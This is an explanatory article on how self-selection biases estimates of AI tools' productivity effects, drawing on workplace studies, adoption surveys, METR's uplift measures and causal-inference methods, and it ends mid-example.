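# Self-selection bias in studies of people who choose to use AI tools

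## What is self-selection, and how does it distort estimates of AI's effect?

Self-selection occurs when people decide for themselves whether to use a tool, which tasks to use it for, and whether to join or stay in a study of it. It makes the effects of artificial intelligence (AI) tools hard to measure, because people who take up a chatbot or a coding assistant often differ from people who do not. Suppose a company finds that its AI users finish more work than their colleagues. The tool may have raised their output, or the company's fastest workers may have been the ones who signed up. Both explanations fit the output figures, and collecting more of the same figures would not show which is right. The same problem affects estimates of how accurate people are with AI help, how much AI speeds up AI research, and how much it helps someone with a dangerous task.

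In *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity*, Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill (2026) encountered this problem in 43 weeks of records on 16,223 software engineers at Microsoft. Engineers who made more use of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, completed more pull requests, which are sets of code changes submitted for review. The researchers called this result "not informative" because the heavier users also spent more time coding. Coding time is a confounder because it is correlated with both Copilot use and output, so the two would be correlated even if Copilot had no effect. They list other differences that could produce the same result, including skill, team, a liking for new tools, and work that divides neatly into pull requests.

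*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap at another software company, following 802 developers for 28 months. Before the early adopters used any of the AI tools in the company's logs, they already produced more pull requests than other developers, by nearly two standard deviations. If output followed a bell curve, the typical early adopter would have been ahead of about 97% of other developers. The researchers therefore chose not to compare the output of adopters and non-adopters directly.

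### Two outcomes for each person

Statisticians reason about such cases with potential outcomes. Jerzy Neyman introduced this notation in 1923 for experiments, and Rubin (1974), in *Estimating Causal Effects of Treatments in Randomized and Nonrandomized Studies*, extended it to studies without random assignment. For a given week, each worker has two potential results. Y1 is the number of tasks the worker would finish with the tool, and Y0 is the number without it. The tool's effect on that worker is Y1 − Y0. Nobody can observe this effect, because a worker either uses the tool that week or does not. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this the fundamental problem of causal inference.

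Average effects are easier to estimate. E denotes an average, and D is 1 for people who use the tool and 0 for people who do not. The average effect, E[Y1 − Y0], compares the mean outcome if everyone in a population used the tool with the mean outcome if no one did. The effect on users, E[Y1 − Y0 | D=1], makes the same comparison only for people who use it. A firm deciding whether its current licences pay for themselves needs the effect on users. If it is considering making the tool compulsory, it also needs to know the effect on people who have so far declined to use it.

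Studies also need to define what "without the tool" means. Safety evaluators use "uplift" to mean the change in a person's performance caused by access to an AI system, compared with a stated alternative such as internet search. In workplace records, the alternative is often unclear. A study by He and colleagues classed 113 developers as never having adopted AI, based on logs from two coding tools, but 36 of them had submitted at least one pull request carrying the company's own label for AI-made work. Heilman and colleagues excluded engineers who never used Copilot, and thought these engineers probably had a different assistant.

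With the notation in place, the company's raw comparison splits into two parts:

E[Y|D=1] − E[Y|D=0] = E[Y1 − Y0 | D=1] + (E[Y0|D=1] − E[Y0|D=0])

The company sees Y1 for its users and Y0 for everyone else, so the raw gap is E[Y1|D=1] − E[Y0|D=0]. Subtracting and adding back E[Y0|D=1], which is what users would have achieved on average without the tool, gives the right-hand side. The raw gap therefore equals the effect on users plus selection on level, the amount by which users would have differed from non-users even if nobody had had the tool.

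An invented company of a hundred workers shows how large the distortion can be. Forty adopt an AI tool and sixty do not.

| Group | Workers | Tasks a week without AI | Tasks a week with AI | Effect of the tool | What the company sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopters | 40 | 12 | 14 | 2 | 14 |
| Non-adopters | 60 | 8 | 8.5 | 0.5 | 8 |

The raw gap is 14 − 8 = 6 tasks a week. AI's effect on users accounts for 2 of these. The other 4 are selection on level, because users would complete 12 tasks without AI while non-users complete 8. The average effect across both groups is 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.1 tasks, which is smaller than the effect on users. A manager who treated the gap of 6 as AI's effect and ordered the sixty non-users to adopt it would expect 360 extra tasks a week but would get 30.

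Cunningham's textbook chapter *Potential Outcomes and Randomization* compares the raw gap with the average effect instead of the effect on users. This adds a third term, the share of non-users multiplied by the difference between the effect on users and the effect on non-users. Here that term is 0.6 × (2 − 0.5) = 0.9, so the raw gap is 1.1 + 4 + 0.9 = 6, the same total as before. A study of this company could therefore remove selection on level entirely and still overestimate the average effect by 0.9 tasks.

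All of this assumes that one worker's use of the tool doesn't affect a colleague's output, which may be false. As AI-written code spread at the company that He and colleagues studied, each reviewer's load roughly doubled. A non-user with twice as much code to review may well finish less of their own.

### The bias can run either way

Suppose now that the struggling workers are the ones who adopt the tool. Forty people who would finish 7 tasks a week without AI use it and finish 9. Sixty stronger colleagues, who would finish 11 without it and 11.5 with it, don't use it. As in the first version, the effect on users is 2 tasks a week and the average effect across all 100 workers is 1.1. But the company now sees users finishing 9 tasks and non-users finishing 11. The raw gap is −2, and a careless analyst would conclude that AI slows people down.

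Surveys of real workforces offer some support for both patterns. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) links adoption to education, longer hours and a worker's own motivation. Together with the early adopters in He and colleagues' data, this would suggest that users start out ahead. By contrast, *Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence in the German Software Engineering Industry* (2026) describes 46 "power users" among 109 survey respondents who tended to have less formal education than the rest. One explanation it offers is that they had performed less well before AI and were catching up. This is a conjecture, since the survey did not measure earlier performance, and the paper also notes that power users may simply have had tasks that suit automation. Selection could therefore bias a study in either direction, so the common inference that the true effect must be smaller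 than the published one needs evidence about the direction of the bias.

Random assignment avoids self-selection bias. Suppose a coin toss decides whether each of the hundred workers in the first example uses AI, and everyone complies. Each group will then be about 40% would-be adopters and 60% would-be non-adopters. The group with AI finishes 0.4 × 14 + 0.6 × 8.5 = 10.7 tasks on average, and the group without it finishes 0.4 × 12 + 0.6 × 8 = 9.6. The difference, 1.1 tasks, is the average effect of AI. Apart from chance differences, random assignment balances the groups on skill, motivation, hours and anything nobody thought to measure, as well as on how much people stand to gain from the tool.

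### Choosing by expected gain

Balance in the gains matters because people's choice to use a tool is usually related to how much they gain from it. Selection on gain means that people who benefit more, or expect to, are more likely to use the tool. The idea goes back to a 1951 article by the economist A. D. Roy about workers who choose between fishing and hunting. Roy asked who would choose which, and how their choices would affect the distribution of earnings. According to Autor (2026) in *Comparative Advantage*, the answer depends on how skill at each activity varies across people, on the technology that turns skill into earnings, and on whether good hunters also tend to be good fishers.

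In the AI version of Roy's model, the choice between fishing and hunting becomes a choice between working with AI and working without it. A worker adopts AI if the gain, Y1 − Y0, exceeds the burden of using it, perhaps the hours it takes to learn the tool or the annoyance of checking its output. In the invented company, a burden equal to one task a week would reproduce the split exactly, because the forty who gain 2 would adopt AI and the sixty who would gain 0.5 would not. Whenever people sort themselves by such a threshold, those above it have a higher mean gain than the whole population, so the effect on users exceeds the average effect. Honore and Heckman (1990), in *The Empirical Content of the Roy Model*, show that under Roy's original assumptions about skill, workers who follow their comparative advantage have less unequal earnings than if they had been assigned at random.

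People act on the gain they expect, and they may be wrong. If their guesses were unrelated to their actual gains, the effect on users would equal the average effect. If the keenest adopters were the most mistaken about the tool, the effect on users could be lower than the average. How well workers can predict their own gains from AI has to be measured, because the Roy model does not determine it.

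In Cunningham's medical example, a doctor knows how long each of ten patients would live with and without a ventilator, and ventilates the five who would benefit. Those five gain 4.4 years on average. The other five would have lost an average of 3.2 years, so the average effect over all ten is 0.6. Yet the ventilated patients die 0.4 years sooner than the others on average, because they were much sicker to begin with. Without ventilators, they would have lived 4.8 years less than the others (selection on level), and 4.4 − 4.8 = −0.4. The doctor's good judgment biases the comparison. Cunningham then repeats the exercise with 100,000 simulated patients, and the larger sample does not remove the bias. The average effect is 0.59 years, but the raw gap with the all-knowing doctor is 0.24. A second doctor, who ventilates the first 50,000 arrivals without assessing them, produces a gap of 0.56,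 which is close to the true effect.

The economist James Heckman made the problem central to applied economics. In the 1970s Heckman worked on what became known as sample selection. Data on women's wages covered only women who had taken jobs, and women with poor offers had more often stayed at home, so these wages were a misleading guide to what women in general could earn. Heckman's remedy was to model the decision to take a job together with the wage, and to correct the wage estimates for that decision. The correction depends on how accurate the model of the decision is. It is most convincing when some factor affects whether people work but does not otherwise affect their wage, and such factors are hard to find. Heckman (2001) counted the diversity of people's behavior among the field's main empirical findings in a Nobel lecture, *Micro Data, Heterogeneity, and the Evaluation of Public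 Policy*.

Adjusting for ability is not enough, because people gain different amounts from AI. Take two programmers who both finish 10 tasks a week without AI. One writes new services and would finish 13 with it. The other maintains an old codebase that the tool handles badly, and would stay at 10. Only the first adopts it. A researcher who matches the pair on past output removes selection on level completely and finds a gap of 3 tasks. That is the correct effect for the programmer who adopted, but it is twice the pair's average effect of 1.5 and can't be used to predict what would happen if the second programmer adopted. He and colleagues found a similar pattern in real code repositories, estimating that adoption raised output by about 44% in those created since 2022 and by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones.

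The same gap appears in *Intuition to Evidence* (2025), a company study of an AI tool called DeputyDev. It reports that heavy adopters were not systematically better performers at the outset, and treats this as an answer to concerns about selection bias. This is a good check for selection on level, but it doesn't show whether the heavy adopters were the engineers whose work the tool suited best. If they were, pushing light users to use it more would yield less than the comparison between the two groups suggests. Past performance also doesn't fully capture level. An engineer with an average record who has just taken on a demanding project may start using AI and working longer hours in the same week.

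### Four points at which people choose

Self-selection enters most obviously when people decide whether to use the tool at all. *Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two years of logs from 400 developers who used AI in their programming software and 400 who did not. The number of characters typed rose by 587 a month among users and by 75 among non-users. Comparing growth instead of totals removes any fixed difference between the groups, but developers whose workload was already growing may have been more likely to start using AI.

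People also choose which tasks to give to AI, and this biases even studies that compare each person only with themselves. Suppose a routine change takes a programmer 2 hours by hand and 1.5 with AI, while a hard change takes 10 hours either way. If the programmer uses AI only for the routine changes, comparing those tasks with the others makes AI appear to cut the time from 10 hours to 1.5, when it actually saves half an hour on each routine change and nothing on the hard ones. Task choice can distort measures of quality in the same way. He and colleagues found that developers who adopted AI reversed more earlier changes than before, but that these reversals did not grow as a share of their pull requests. They are cautious about such signs of quality, partly because safer changes may be more likely to be labeled as AI-made.

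People also choose whether to join a study. Sergeyuk and colleagues supplemented their logs with a survey, inviting 1,231 developers who had earlier said they used AI tools. Sixty-seven completed it, about one in twenty. People who respond may well have stronger feelings about AI, positive or negative, than people who don't.

Randomization does not undo this kind of choice, because it assigns only people who have already agreed to take part. If only the forty would-be adopters from the first example joined a trial, it would find an effect of 2. If those forty stayed away because they didn't want to risk a period without AI, and only the other sixty joined, it would find 0.5. Both trials would have internal validity, meaning that each estimate is correct for the people, tasks and conditions in the study. They would lack external validity, which is how far a result holds beyond those people,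 tasks and conditions. In their own study, He and colleagues describe the threat to internal validity as developers choosing when to adopt. On external validity, they note that the company did not limit spending on AI tools, had many new repositories and had publicly committed to doubling output, so they would read their estimates as an upper bound rather than an industry average.

When people leave a trial early, its result can be wrong even for the people who enrolled. If the would-be adopters assigned to the group without AI in the coin-toss example get fed up and quit, only people who finish 8 tasks a week remain in that group. The group with AI still averages 10.7, so the trial reports an effect of 2.7 when the true average effect is 1.1. The dropouts have reintroduced selection on level after the randomization.

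Researchers have three main kinds of evidence, which differ in how much choice they leave to participants. Deployment data record ordinary use, in which people choose whether to use the tool, so the analyst must rely on an assumption such as parallel trends (that adopters and non-adopters would have changed alike had nobody adopted). An encouragement design randomizes an offer, reminder or subsidy and lets participants decide whether to use the tool. It yields an intention-to-treat effect (the difference between the groups as randomly assigned) and, with further assumptions, the effect on compliers, who use the tool if offered it and would not otherwise. A randomized trial assigns whether participants use the tool, which removes selection on both level and gain among them, provided that they follow the assignment and stay to the end.

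That condition has become harder to meet as the tools have spread. Heilman and colleagues decided against a randomized experiment at Microsoft because Copilot was already widely used there, and engineers who lost it would have switched to another assistant. They argued that the experiment would have measured the effect of losing a tool rather than the benefit of having one.

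## Who uses AI tools, and which tasks do they give them?

By May 2026, 45% of American workers used generative AI in their jobs, according to *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026). The figure comes from a national online survey of adults aged 18 to 64, with about 5,000 respondents in each round. To find out what people used AI for, the researchers showed each worker the ten most important tasks for their occupation, taken from O*NET, a US database that breaks jobs down into tasks. They asked which of these tasks the worker did and, of those, which ones AI regularly helped with.

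The researchers call adoption "widespread but shallow". At least a fifth of workers used AI in more than 80% of occupations, but at least half used it in only about 40%. Adoption ranged from 87% among computer and information research scientists to 5% among animal caretakers. Rates were lower for individual tasks, exceeding 50% for fewer than 3% of tasks and 70% for none. The occupations with the most users are mainly professional and managerial jobs that paid well before AI, so a raw comparison of users' and non-users' pay would overstate AI's effect on earnings.

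Comparing people within the same occupation deals with that problem, but occupation accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in who uses AI at work. Bick and colleagues also examined about 55,600 pairs of a worker and a task. The task explains 11% of the variation in whether the worker used AI for it, and adding the worker's age, sex, race and education raises this to 13%. Allowing each worker a general tendency to use AI, whatever the task, raises it to 44%. Some people use AI for much of their work while colleagues with the same tasks and a similar background do not. The researchers suggest that skills, beliefs, willingness to experiment and the workplace may explain the difference. Skilled and enterprising workers would probably have outperformed others even without AI, so comparing users with non-users would overstate AI's benefit, even after matching them on occupation and demographics.

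People may also avoid AI for reasons that have little to do with how much it would help them. Bick and colleagues predicted each occupation's adoption from published ratings of how far language models could speed up its tasks. They predicted that 54% of receptionists and information clerks would use AI, but only 7.6% did. For chief executives, the prediction was 52% and the actual figure was 80%. The researchers suspect that clerical staff face confidentiality rules, fixed procedures and weak incentives, while people with more autonomy can use what they like. If such barriers explain most non-use, many non-users would gain as much as users do, and the effect on users would be close to the average effect. Bick and colleagues' economic model assumes that everyone who does a given task would gain equally from AI and that only the barriers to adopting it vary, but their survey can't test this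 assumption.

Adoption also spreads from one task to another. People who had used AI for at least six months used it for about 0.4 more tasks than newer users, after adjustment for occupation and the number of tasks they did. Part of this gap may be selection, since keen people start earlier. A second result is harder to explain by selection. For each task a worker did, the researchers predicted the worker's AI use on their other tasks from how popular AI was for those tasks among other people. When this predicted use was 10 percentage points higher, the worker was 5 to 7 points more likely to use AI for the task in question. This suggests that people learn to use AI where it is obviously helpful and then apply it elsewhere, provided that keen users do not seek out combinations of tasks for which AI is popular within their broad occupation. The group of users therefore changes as people learn,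 and an effect measured among the users of 2025 may not hold for those of 2026.

### Social scientists and freelancers

Gaps in adoption can be wider for newer tools. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) reports on a survey of 1,260 quantitative social scientists in February and March 2026. (Anthropic makes the chatbot Claude and the coding agent Claude Code.) While 81% had tried generative AI in their research, only 20% regularly used a coding agent, a program that can write and run an analysis by itself. The rate was 39% among economists, 25% among political scientists and 4% among education researchers. Researchers with typically male names used coding agents at more than twice the rate of those with typically female names, and researchers at top universities were 40% more likely to use them than those elsewhere. Just over a quarter of doctoral students and postdocs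 used them, more than twice the rate among tenured professors.

These traits would bias a raw comparison of research output in different directions. Economists routinely circulate working papers before publication, so counting working papers would make the agents look more useful than they are. The extra money and research time at top universities would have the same effect, as would the gender gap if the men in the sample had longer publication records or fewer other duties. Career stage probably has the opposite effect. Doctoral students usually have fewer papers under way than professors, so their higher adoption of coding agents would hide part of any benefit.

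Anthropic's researchers adjusted for discipline, career stage and the week of the survey, but not for gender or university. Over the previous six months, users of coding agents had posted about 75% more working papers and started about 10% more empirical projects than comparable non-users, but they had not submitted more papers to journals. Anthropic calls the comparison purely descriptive and says the early adopters may already have been more productive. The journal figures count slightly against this explanation. Many papers submitted in those months must have been started before coding agents became popular, so if the users had always been more productive, they should have submitted more papers too. But the survey can't rule out that the users were simply at a point in their work when they were starting new projects.

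The respondents had also selected themselves. Anthropic recruited them for a randomized trial that offered access to Claude, and it expects them to use AI more and be more optimistic about it than the people who ignored the invitation. The true share of social scientists using coding agents at the time may therefore have been below 20%.

Surveys rely on what people remember and are willing to report, but Cui, Dias and Ye (2026), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, had records of each use of a tool on Freelancer.com, a marketplace where people bid for short-term jobs. In April 2023, the site gave workers on its more expensive membership plans a button that wrote a cover letter. Among workers with access, 47% used it in fewer than a tenth of their bids, including many who never tried it, and 26% used it in more than nine-tenths.

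Before the tool arrived, the workers who would later use it sent far more bids than those who would have access but not use it. The two groups' cover letters matched the job advertisements about equally well, and similar shares of their bids succeeded. The bias therefore depends on which outcome a researcher compares. A researcher who compared the number of jobs won would attribute to the tool wins that came from the users' habit of bidding more. Success per bid would be much less affected by earlier differences between the groups.

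Access to the tool improved the match between cover letter and job advertisement more for workers who had tailored their letters less in the past. Workers one standard deviation above the average in earlier tailoring improved about half as much as average workers. But users and non-users had started at similar levels, so there is little sign on this measure that people with more to gain were more likely to use the tool.

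Many people use AI tools either almost always or almost never, which also limits comparisons of the same person's work with and without AI. On Freelancer.com, such a comparison would rely mostly on the 27% of workers who fell between these extremes.

### Padded use under a mandate

An employer could try to eliminate self-selection by requiring everyone to use AI. Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Less Is More*, studied a large medical-device company in China that did this. In March 2025 the company gave its office, sales and research staff an AI assistant that could search internal documents, but only 14.8% tried it in the first month. Management then required about 5,000 employees to submit at least 200 queries a month, with a warning for a first failure and a fine for repeated ones. By the end of June, 59% had used the assistant at least once. The rest had not, so even a mandate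 with penalties left some room for choice.

Many of those who complied were filling a quota. Among employees who used the assistant in a given month, 12% submitted exactly 200 queries and 95% submitted no more than 220. Use was low in the first half of the month and more than doubled in the last few working days. Gong and colleagues had the text of every query and classified 31% as exact repeats, personal or off-task.

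After complaints about the burden, headquarters cut the target to 100. Some branches applied the change in July, others later, and 15 kept the old target until the end of the year. Gong and colleagues compared branches before and after they switched, and estimated that the lower target reduced use by 29 queries per employee a month. Repeated and off-task queries made up 26 of the 29, and the change in other queries was not statistically significant. Sales rose by about 7% among the roughly 500 sales employees whose results the researchers could see. These employees worked in only eight branches, and the researchers could not tell whether sales rose because staff spent less time padding their query counts or because they used the assistant better.

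A researcher who treated every query the company counted as real use would have concluded that more AI use lowered sales. Queries made only to pad the count take time and accomplish nothing, so they lower the apparent benefit of each query. Where use is voluntary, query counts may instead lead researchers to overstate the benefit, as with the Microsoft engineers who used Copilot more because they spent more time coding.

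People can also pad their output to meet a target. The software company that He and colleagues studied had told its engineers to double their merged pull requests, which they could have done by splitting the same work into smaller pieces. The researchers found that the added pull requests were larger and contained proportionally more new features and bug fixes, so splitting does not explain the rise.

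### Three measures of uplift

Even a perfect record of who used AI, and how much, would leave open what they used it for. People give AI the tasks it does well, and once it has made a task cheap they do more of it. A measure of time saved then depends on whose list of tasks the researcher uses. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, distinguishes three measures of uplift:

- **Uplift on old tasks** takes the tasks a person would do on a typical day without AI, and divides the time they take without AI by the time they take with it.
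- **Uplift on new tasks** makes the same calculation for the tasks a person chooses once AI is available, including any they still do by hand.
- **Uplift in value** compares how much a day's work is worth with and without AI, and lets the person choose different tasks in each case.

METR gives the example of a software engineer who works eight hours a day, split equally between documents and pull requests. AI doubles the engineer's speed on pull requests but doesn't change it on documents.

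| Task | Time each without AI | Number a day without AI | Time each with AI | Number a day with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document | 1 hour | 4 | 1 hour | 4 |
| Pull request | 1 hour | 4 | ½ hour | 8 |

The old tasks are four documents and four pull requests. They take 8 hours without AI and 4 + 2 = 6 hours with it, so uplift on old tasks is 8/6, a gain of 33%. The new tasks are four documents and eight pull requests. They would take 12 hours without AI and take 8 with it, so uplift on new tasks is 12/8, a gain of 50%. Both figures are correct for the same engineer using the same tool.

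The gain in value lies somewhere between them. METR gives the general ranking as:

uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks

The engineer's choices alone are enough to bound the gain in value. With AI, the engineer could finish the old mix of tasks in 6 hours and fill the rest of the 8-hour day with more of the same, producing a third more of everything. An engineer who picks a different mix must think it at least as good, so the gain is at least 33%. The new mix would have taken 12 hours without AI, so the engineer could have done two-thirds of it in an 8-hour day before AI, but chose four documents and four pull requests instead. The old day's work must therefore have been worth at least two-thirds as much as the new day's, so the gain is at most 50%.

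The uplift in value falls between the uplifts on old and new tasks, at a point that depends on how well one kind of work can substitute for the other. METR suggests measuring value as the square root of the number of documents times the number of pull requests. Value then rises from √16 = 4 to √32 ≈ 5.66, or by 41%. The range widens as the speed-up grows. If a pull request takes five hours by hand and one hour with AI, the uplift is 67% on old tasks, 124% in value and 200% on new tasks.

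*Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) sets out the conditions for the ranking. (This is Tom Cunningham of METR, not the Cunningham who wrote the textbook chapter on potential outcomes.) The person has a fixed amount of time, knows how long each task takes with and without AI, and chooses the most valuable mix. Doubling the amount of every task must also double the value. Economists proved the same result long ago for the cost of living, with prices in place of hours.

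METR warns that real people may not meet these conditions. They act on the speed-up they think AI gives them, they sometimes use AI to learn the tool rather than to save time now, and their employers may reward the wrong things. A mistaken belief can reverse the ranking. Suppose the engineer in the example wrongly thinks that AI speeds up documents, and so writes six documents and four pull requests. These tasks would take 10 hours without AI and take 8 with it. Uplift on new tasks is then 25%, below the 33% on old tasks, and value rises by only 22% under the square-root formula.

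### Tasks done only because AI made them cheap

Uplift on new tasks can also greatly overstate the value of AI. Suppose AI doesn't speed up an engineer's usual work, but can build a dashboard in one hour that would take 40 hours by hand. The engineer spends seven hours on the usual work and one on the dashboard. Without AI, that day's work would have taken 47 hours, so uplift on new tasks is 47/8, or almost sixfold, while uplift on old tasks is zero.

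The engineer's choices show that the dashboard is worth more than one hour of ordinary work and less than 40. If it is worth two hours, the day's value rose by one-eighth. If the dashboard had taken 400 hours by hand, uplift on new tasks would be about 51-fold, but the day's value would still have risen by one-eighth. METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for work that a person does only because AI has made it quick.

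Cunningham and Whitfill prove that such tasks can inflate uplift on new tasks without limit, and they suspect that these tasks are common. One of the two began building personal apps with Claude Code once a model could produce a working app from a single request, and he finished jobs in minutes that would have taken months. But he had built almost no apps before, even when earlier models had made it much easier, and they take this as evidence that the apps were not worth much to him. The same reasoning may partly explain why workers feel several times more productive while national productivity grows modestly.

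### Estimates from chat transcripts

Transcripts of conversations with AI record only new tasks for which people used AI. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), by Alex Tamkin and Peter McCrory, uses 100,000 of these transcripts. Claude read each one and estimated how long the task would have taken a competent professional without AI and how long the user took with AI. By these estimates, the average task would have taken about 90 minutes without AI, and AI cut the time by about 80%.

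To estimate the effect on the whole economy, Tamkin and McCrory matched the conversations to O*NET tasks and weighted each task by its share of working time and of the national wage bill. They counted tasks missing from the sample as unchanged. They concluded that the models of late 2025 could raise US labor productivity by 1.8% a year if everyone came to use them over ten years. In METR's simpler reconstruction of the calculation, people used Claude for tasks that make up about 11% of work by wages, and 0.11 × ln 5 gives a total gain of roughly 17%, or close to 1.8% a year over ten years.

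Using the logarithm means assuming that people keep spending the same share of their time on the faster tasks. Cunningham (2026), in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, works out what happens if that share changes, using a very similar case in which AI makes a tenth of a person's work five times faster.

| How people respond to the speed-up | Rise in output if the tenth is measured before AI | Rise in output if it is measured after AI |
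|---|---|---|
| They need the tasks in fixed proportions, so they move time to the slower work | 8.7% | 40% |
| They keep the same share of time on each | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| They switch readily to the faster work (elasticity of substitution of 2) | 40% | 8.7% |

The two columns run in opposite directions because a tenth refers to something different in each. If people switch readily and the faster work takes up a tenth of their time after AI, it took up only about 2% before, and speeding up 2% of someone's work cannot raise their output much.

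Tamkin and McCrory took their weights from O*NET, which describes jobs largely as they were before AI. METR notes that the 17% estimate might therefore be too low, because it leaves out what people gain by moving toward the work that AI has made faster. But METR thinks it is more likely too high. An O*NET task is really a group of tasks, such as preparing "invoices, reports, memos, letters" and other documents. Someone may well use Claude to turn source material into a memo in a fifth of the usual time. The calculation applies that fivefold speed-up to all the document work in the job, including letters that need a phone call first or that the writer could have typed in a minute. If people have moved within the group toward the documents that Claude handles best, the transcripts could show a very large speed-up even if the gain in value is very small. People are also more likely to open Claude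 when they expect it to save them time.

Tamkin and McCrory raise the point about selection themselves, along with other limitations. The conversations did not show how long people spent checking or correcting Claude's work afterward, and the AI output may have been worse than a professional's. Randomized trials had mostly found smaller savings, between 14% and 56%, and some had found that AI slowed people down. They also tested Claude's time estimates on 1,000 software tasks for which developers had recorded their hours. The estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the actual times, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own forecasts. That is respectable, but the test covered only software tasks and only estimates of how long work takes without AI.

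In the survey by Bick and colleagues, no task had an adoption rate above 70%, so "everyone will use AI" looks like a strong assumption. They point out that chat logs have no data on people who do not use AI, so researchers have to get the adoption rate from another source. They also doubt that software can reliably match chats to O*NET tasks without knowing the user's job. More than 15% of ChatGPT conversations were classified as editing documents, although only 2.4% of workers are in occupations for which O*NET lists that task. Across 332 tasks, the correlation between a task's share in the survey and its share in the chat data was only 0.11 for ChatGPT, 0.34 for Claude and 0.10 for Microsoft Copilot.

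In a smaller study, the researcher could ask users what they would have done without AI. METR (2026) collected 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its own technical staff in January 2026, and used a language model to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have taken to do the same work. Each person's estimated speed-up ranged from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold. METR treats these figures as a soft upper limit on the true productivity gain. The staff members' own estimates were all lower than the model's. One person would not have done 3.5 of 8 pull requests without AI, and those accounted for about 47% of the estimated time without AI. The transcripts also leave out the rest of the workday. Someone who codes four times faster for four hours and then spends four hours in meetings does 20 hours' worth of work in 8, an overall speed-up of 2.5-fold.

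Randomized trials are still subject to selection bias if the participants supply the tasks. Cunningham notes that most participants in an earlier trial of software engineers were not yet using AI when they chose their tasks, whereas participants in later trials would be. Regular users will tend to list new tasks, including some they would never have attempted without AI, which raises the measured uplift. The measured uplift would be lower if developers withheld the tasks they least want to do without AI.

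## Can data from ordinary deployments be corrected for who adopted?

Researchers can correct deployment data for some differences between adopters and non-adopters. They can adjust for traits they have measured. They can also compare people with their own past, which removes the effects of traits that stay constant, even unmeasured ones. Differences that begin at the moment of adoption are the hardest to remove. For example, a new project may lead someone both to try an AI tool and to produce more.

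### Adjusting for measured traits

The simplest correction compares adopters with non-adopters who have the same recorded characteristics, such as seniority. Suppose 30 of a company's 40 adopters are senior, but only 15 of its 60 non-adopters are. Without AI, senior workers finish 12 tasks a week and junior workers finish 6. The adopters, using AI, average 12.5 tasks and the non-adopters average 7.5, a raw gap of 5.

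Matching compares each adopter with a non-adopter of the same rank, using some non-adopters more than once. Weighting keeps everyone but counts the senior non-adopters more heavily, so that seniors make up three-quarters of both groups. Either way, the non-adopters' average becomes 0.75 × 12 + 0.25 × 6 = 10.5, and the gap shrinks to 2.

Exact matches are hard to find when researchers match people on many traits. They can instead estimate a propensity score, the probability that a person with given traits adopts the tool, and match or weight on that score. They can also use regression to predict output from traits and AI use. "Doubly robust" methods combine a model of adoption with a model of output, and in large samples only one of the two models has to be correct.

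All these methods need overlap, which means that every kind of adopter has some comparable non-adopters. If every senior engineer at a firm uses AI, for example, there is nobody to compare them with. Researchers can check for overlap in the data. The methods also assume unconfoundedness, which means that among people with the same measured traits, adoption is unrelated to how well they would have done without the tool. Researchers can't check this directly. If the seniors who adopted would have finished 13 tasks without AI instead of 12, the corrected gap of 2 is still 0.75 too high.

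### LaLonde's test

In 1986 the economist Robert LaLonde tested such corrections against the results of an experiment. The National Supported Work program had randomly assigned people with very poor job prospects to either a control group or up to a year of training. In the experiment, training raised annual earnings by about $886 for men and $851 for women. LaLonde then replaced the control group with comparison groups from two national surveys and tried to recover the same figures with the standard corrections of the time.

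*Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (Imbens and Xu, 2024) reviews the results and the four decades of replies. The corrections mostly failed. Men in the two surveys had earned an average of $14,000 and $19,000 in 1975, compared with $3,000 for men in the program. Even after correction, many estimates implied that training had greatly reduced earnings. The estimates also varied widely between models, and tests of how well each model fitted the data did little to help choose between them. Heckman's method, which models the decision to take part, came somewhat closer, but its estimates were imprecise and widely spread.

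Dehejia and Wahba replied in 1999 with more hopeful results. They used only men whose 1974 earnings were also on record, for whom the experiment showed a gain of $1,794. Before any adjustment, these men earned $8,497 less than the respondents in one of the surveys. Dehejia and Wahba used propensity scores to discard respondents who did not resemble the trainees, and their estimates came close to the experimental figure.

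This success depended on the sample. Imbens and Xu repeated the exercise with ten methods, from plain regression to machine learning. With the first survey, the estimates clustered around the experimental result once the researchers removed people without close counterparts. With the second survey, the estimates again resembled one another, but all were negative, while the experiment showed a gain of $306. The margins of error were wide enough that chance could explain the difference. In LaLonde's original sample of men, the methods also produced similar estimates that did not match the experiment.

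Imbens and Xu then ran a placebo test, which looks for an effect where none is possible. They applied the same methods to earnings in 1975, before the training. Every method found a large negative "effect", even with the survey that had given the right answer for 1978. Agreement between methods therefore shows only that they handle the measured traits in similar ways, and they can all share the same hidden bias. Trainees were worse off than survey respondents to begin with, so the remaining bias made training look harmful. If AI adopters start out ahead, the remaining bias would probably make the tool look better than it is.

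Placebo tests sometimes support a correction, as they did when Imbens and Xu reanalyzed a survey of Massachusetts lottery players that recorded six years of earnings before each win. Long records from before adoption are valuable for this reason, and software companies often have them.

### Comparing people with their own past

With such records, a researcher can compare each person's output before and after adoption. This removes every stable trait, including talent and others that are hard to measure. But it assumes that nothing else changed in the meantime, which is unlikely at a company that is also hiring or setting new targets. Difference-in-differences therefore subtracts the change among non-adopters over the same period:

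estimate = (adopters' change) − (non-adopters' change)

In terms of potential outcomes, this estimate equals the tool's effect on users plus a possible error. The error is how much more adopters' output without the tool, Y0, would have risen than non-adopters' output did. The parallel trends assumption is that this error is zero. The two groups may start at different levels, as long as their output would have changed by the same amount without the tool.

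The assumption fails if people adopt AI just as they start a busy project. Suppose a group of developers does both on March 1. The project alone would have raised their output from 10 pull requests a month to 13, and AI adds another 2.

| Pull requests a month | January | February | March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopters, as observed | 10 | 10 | 15 |
| Adopters, if they had not adopted | 10 | 10 | 13 |
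| Non-adopters | 8 | 8 | 9 |

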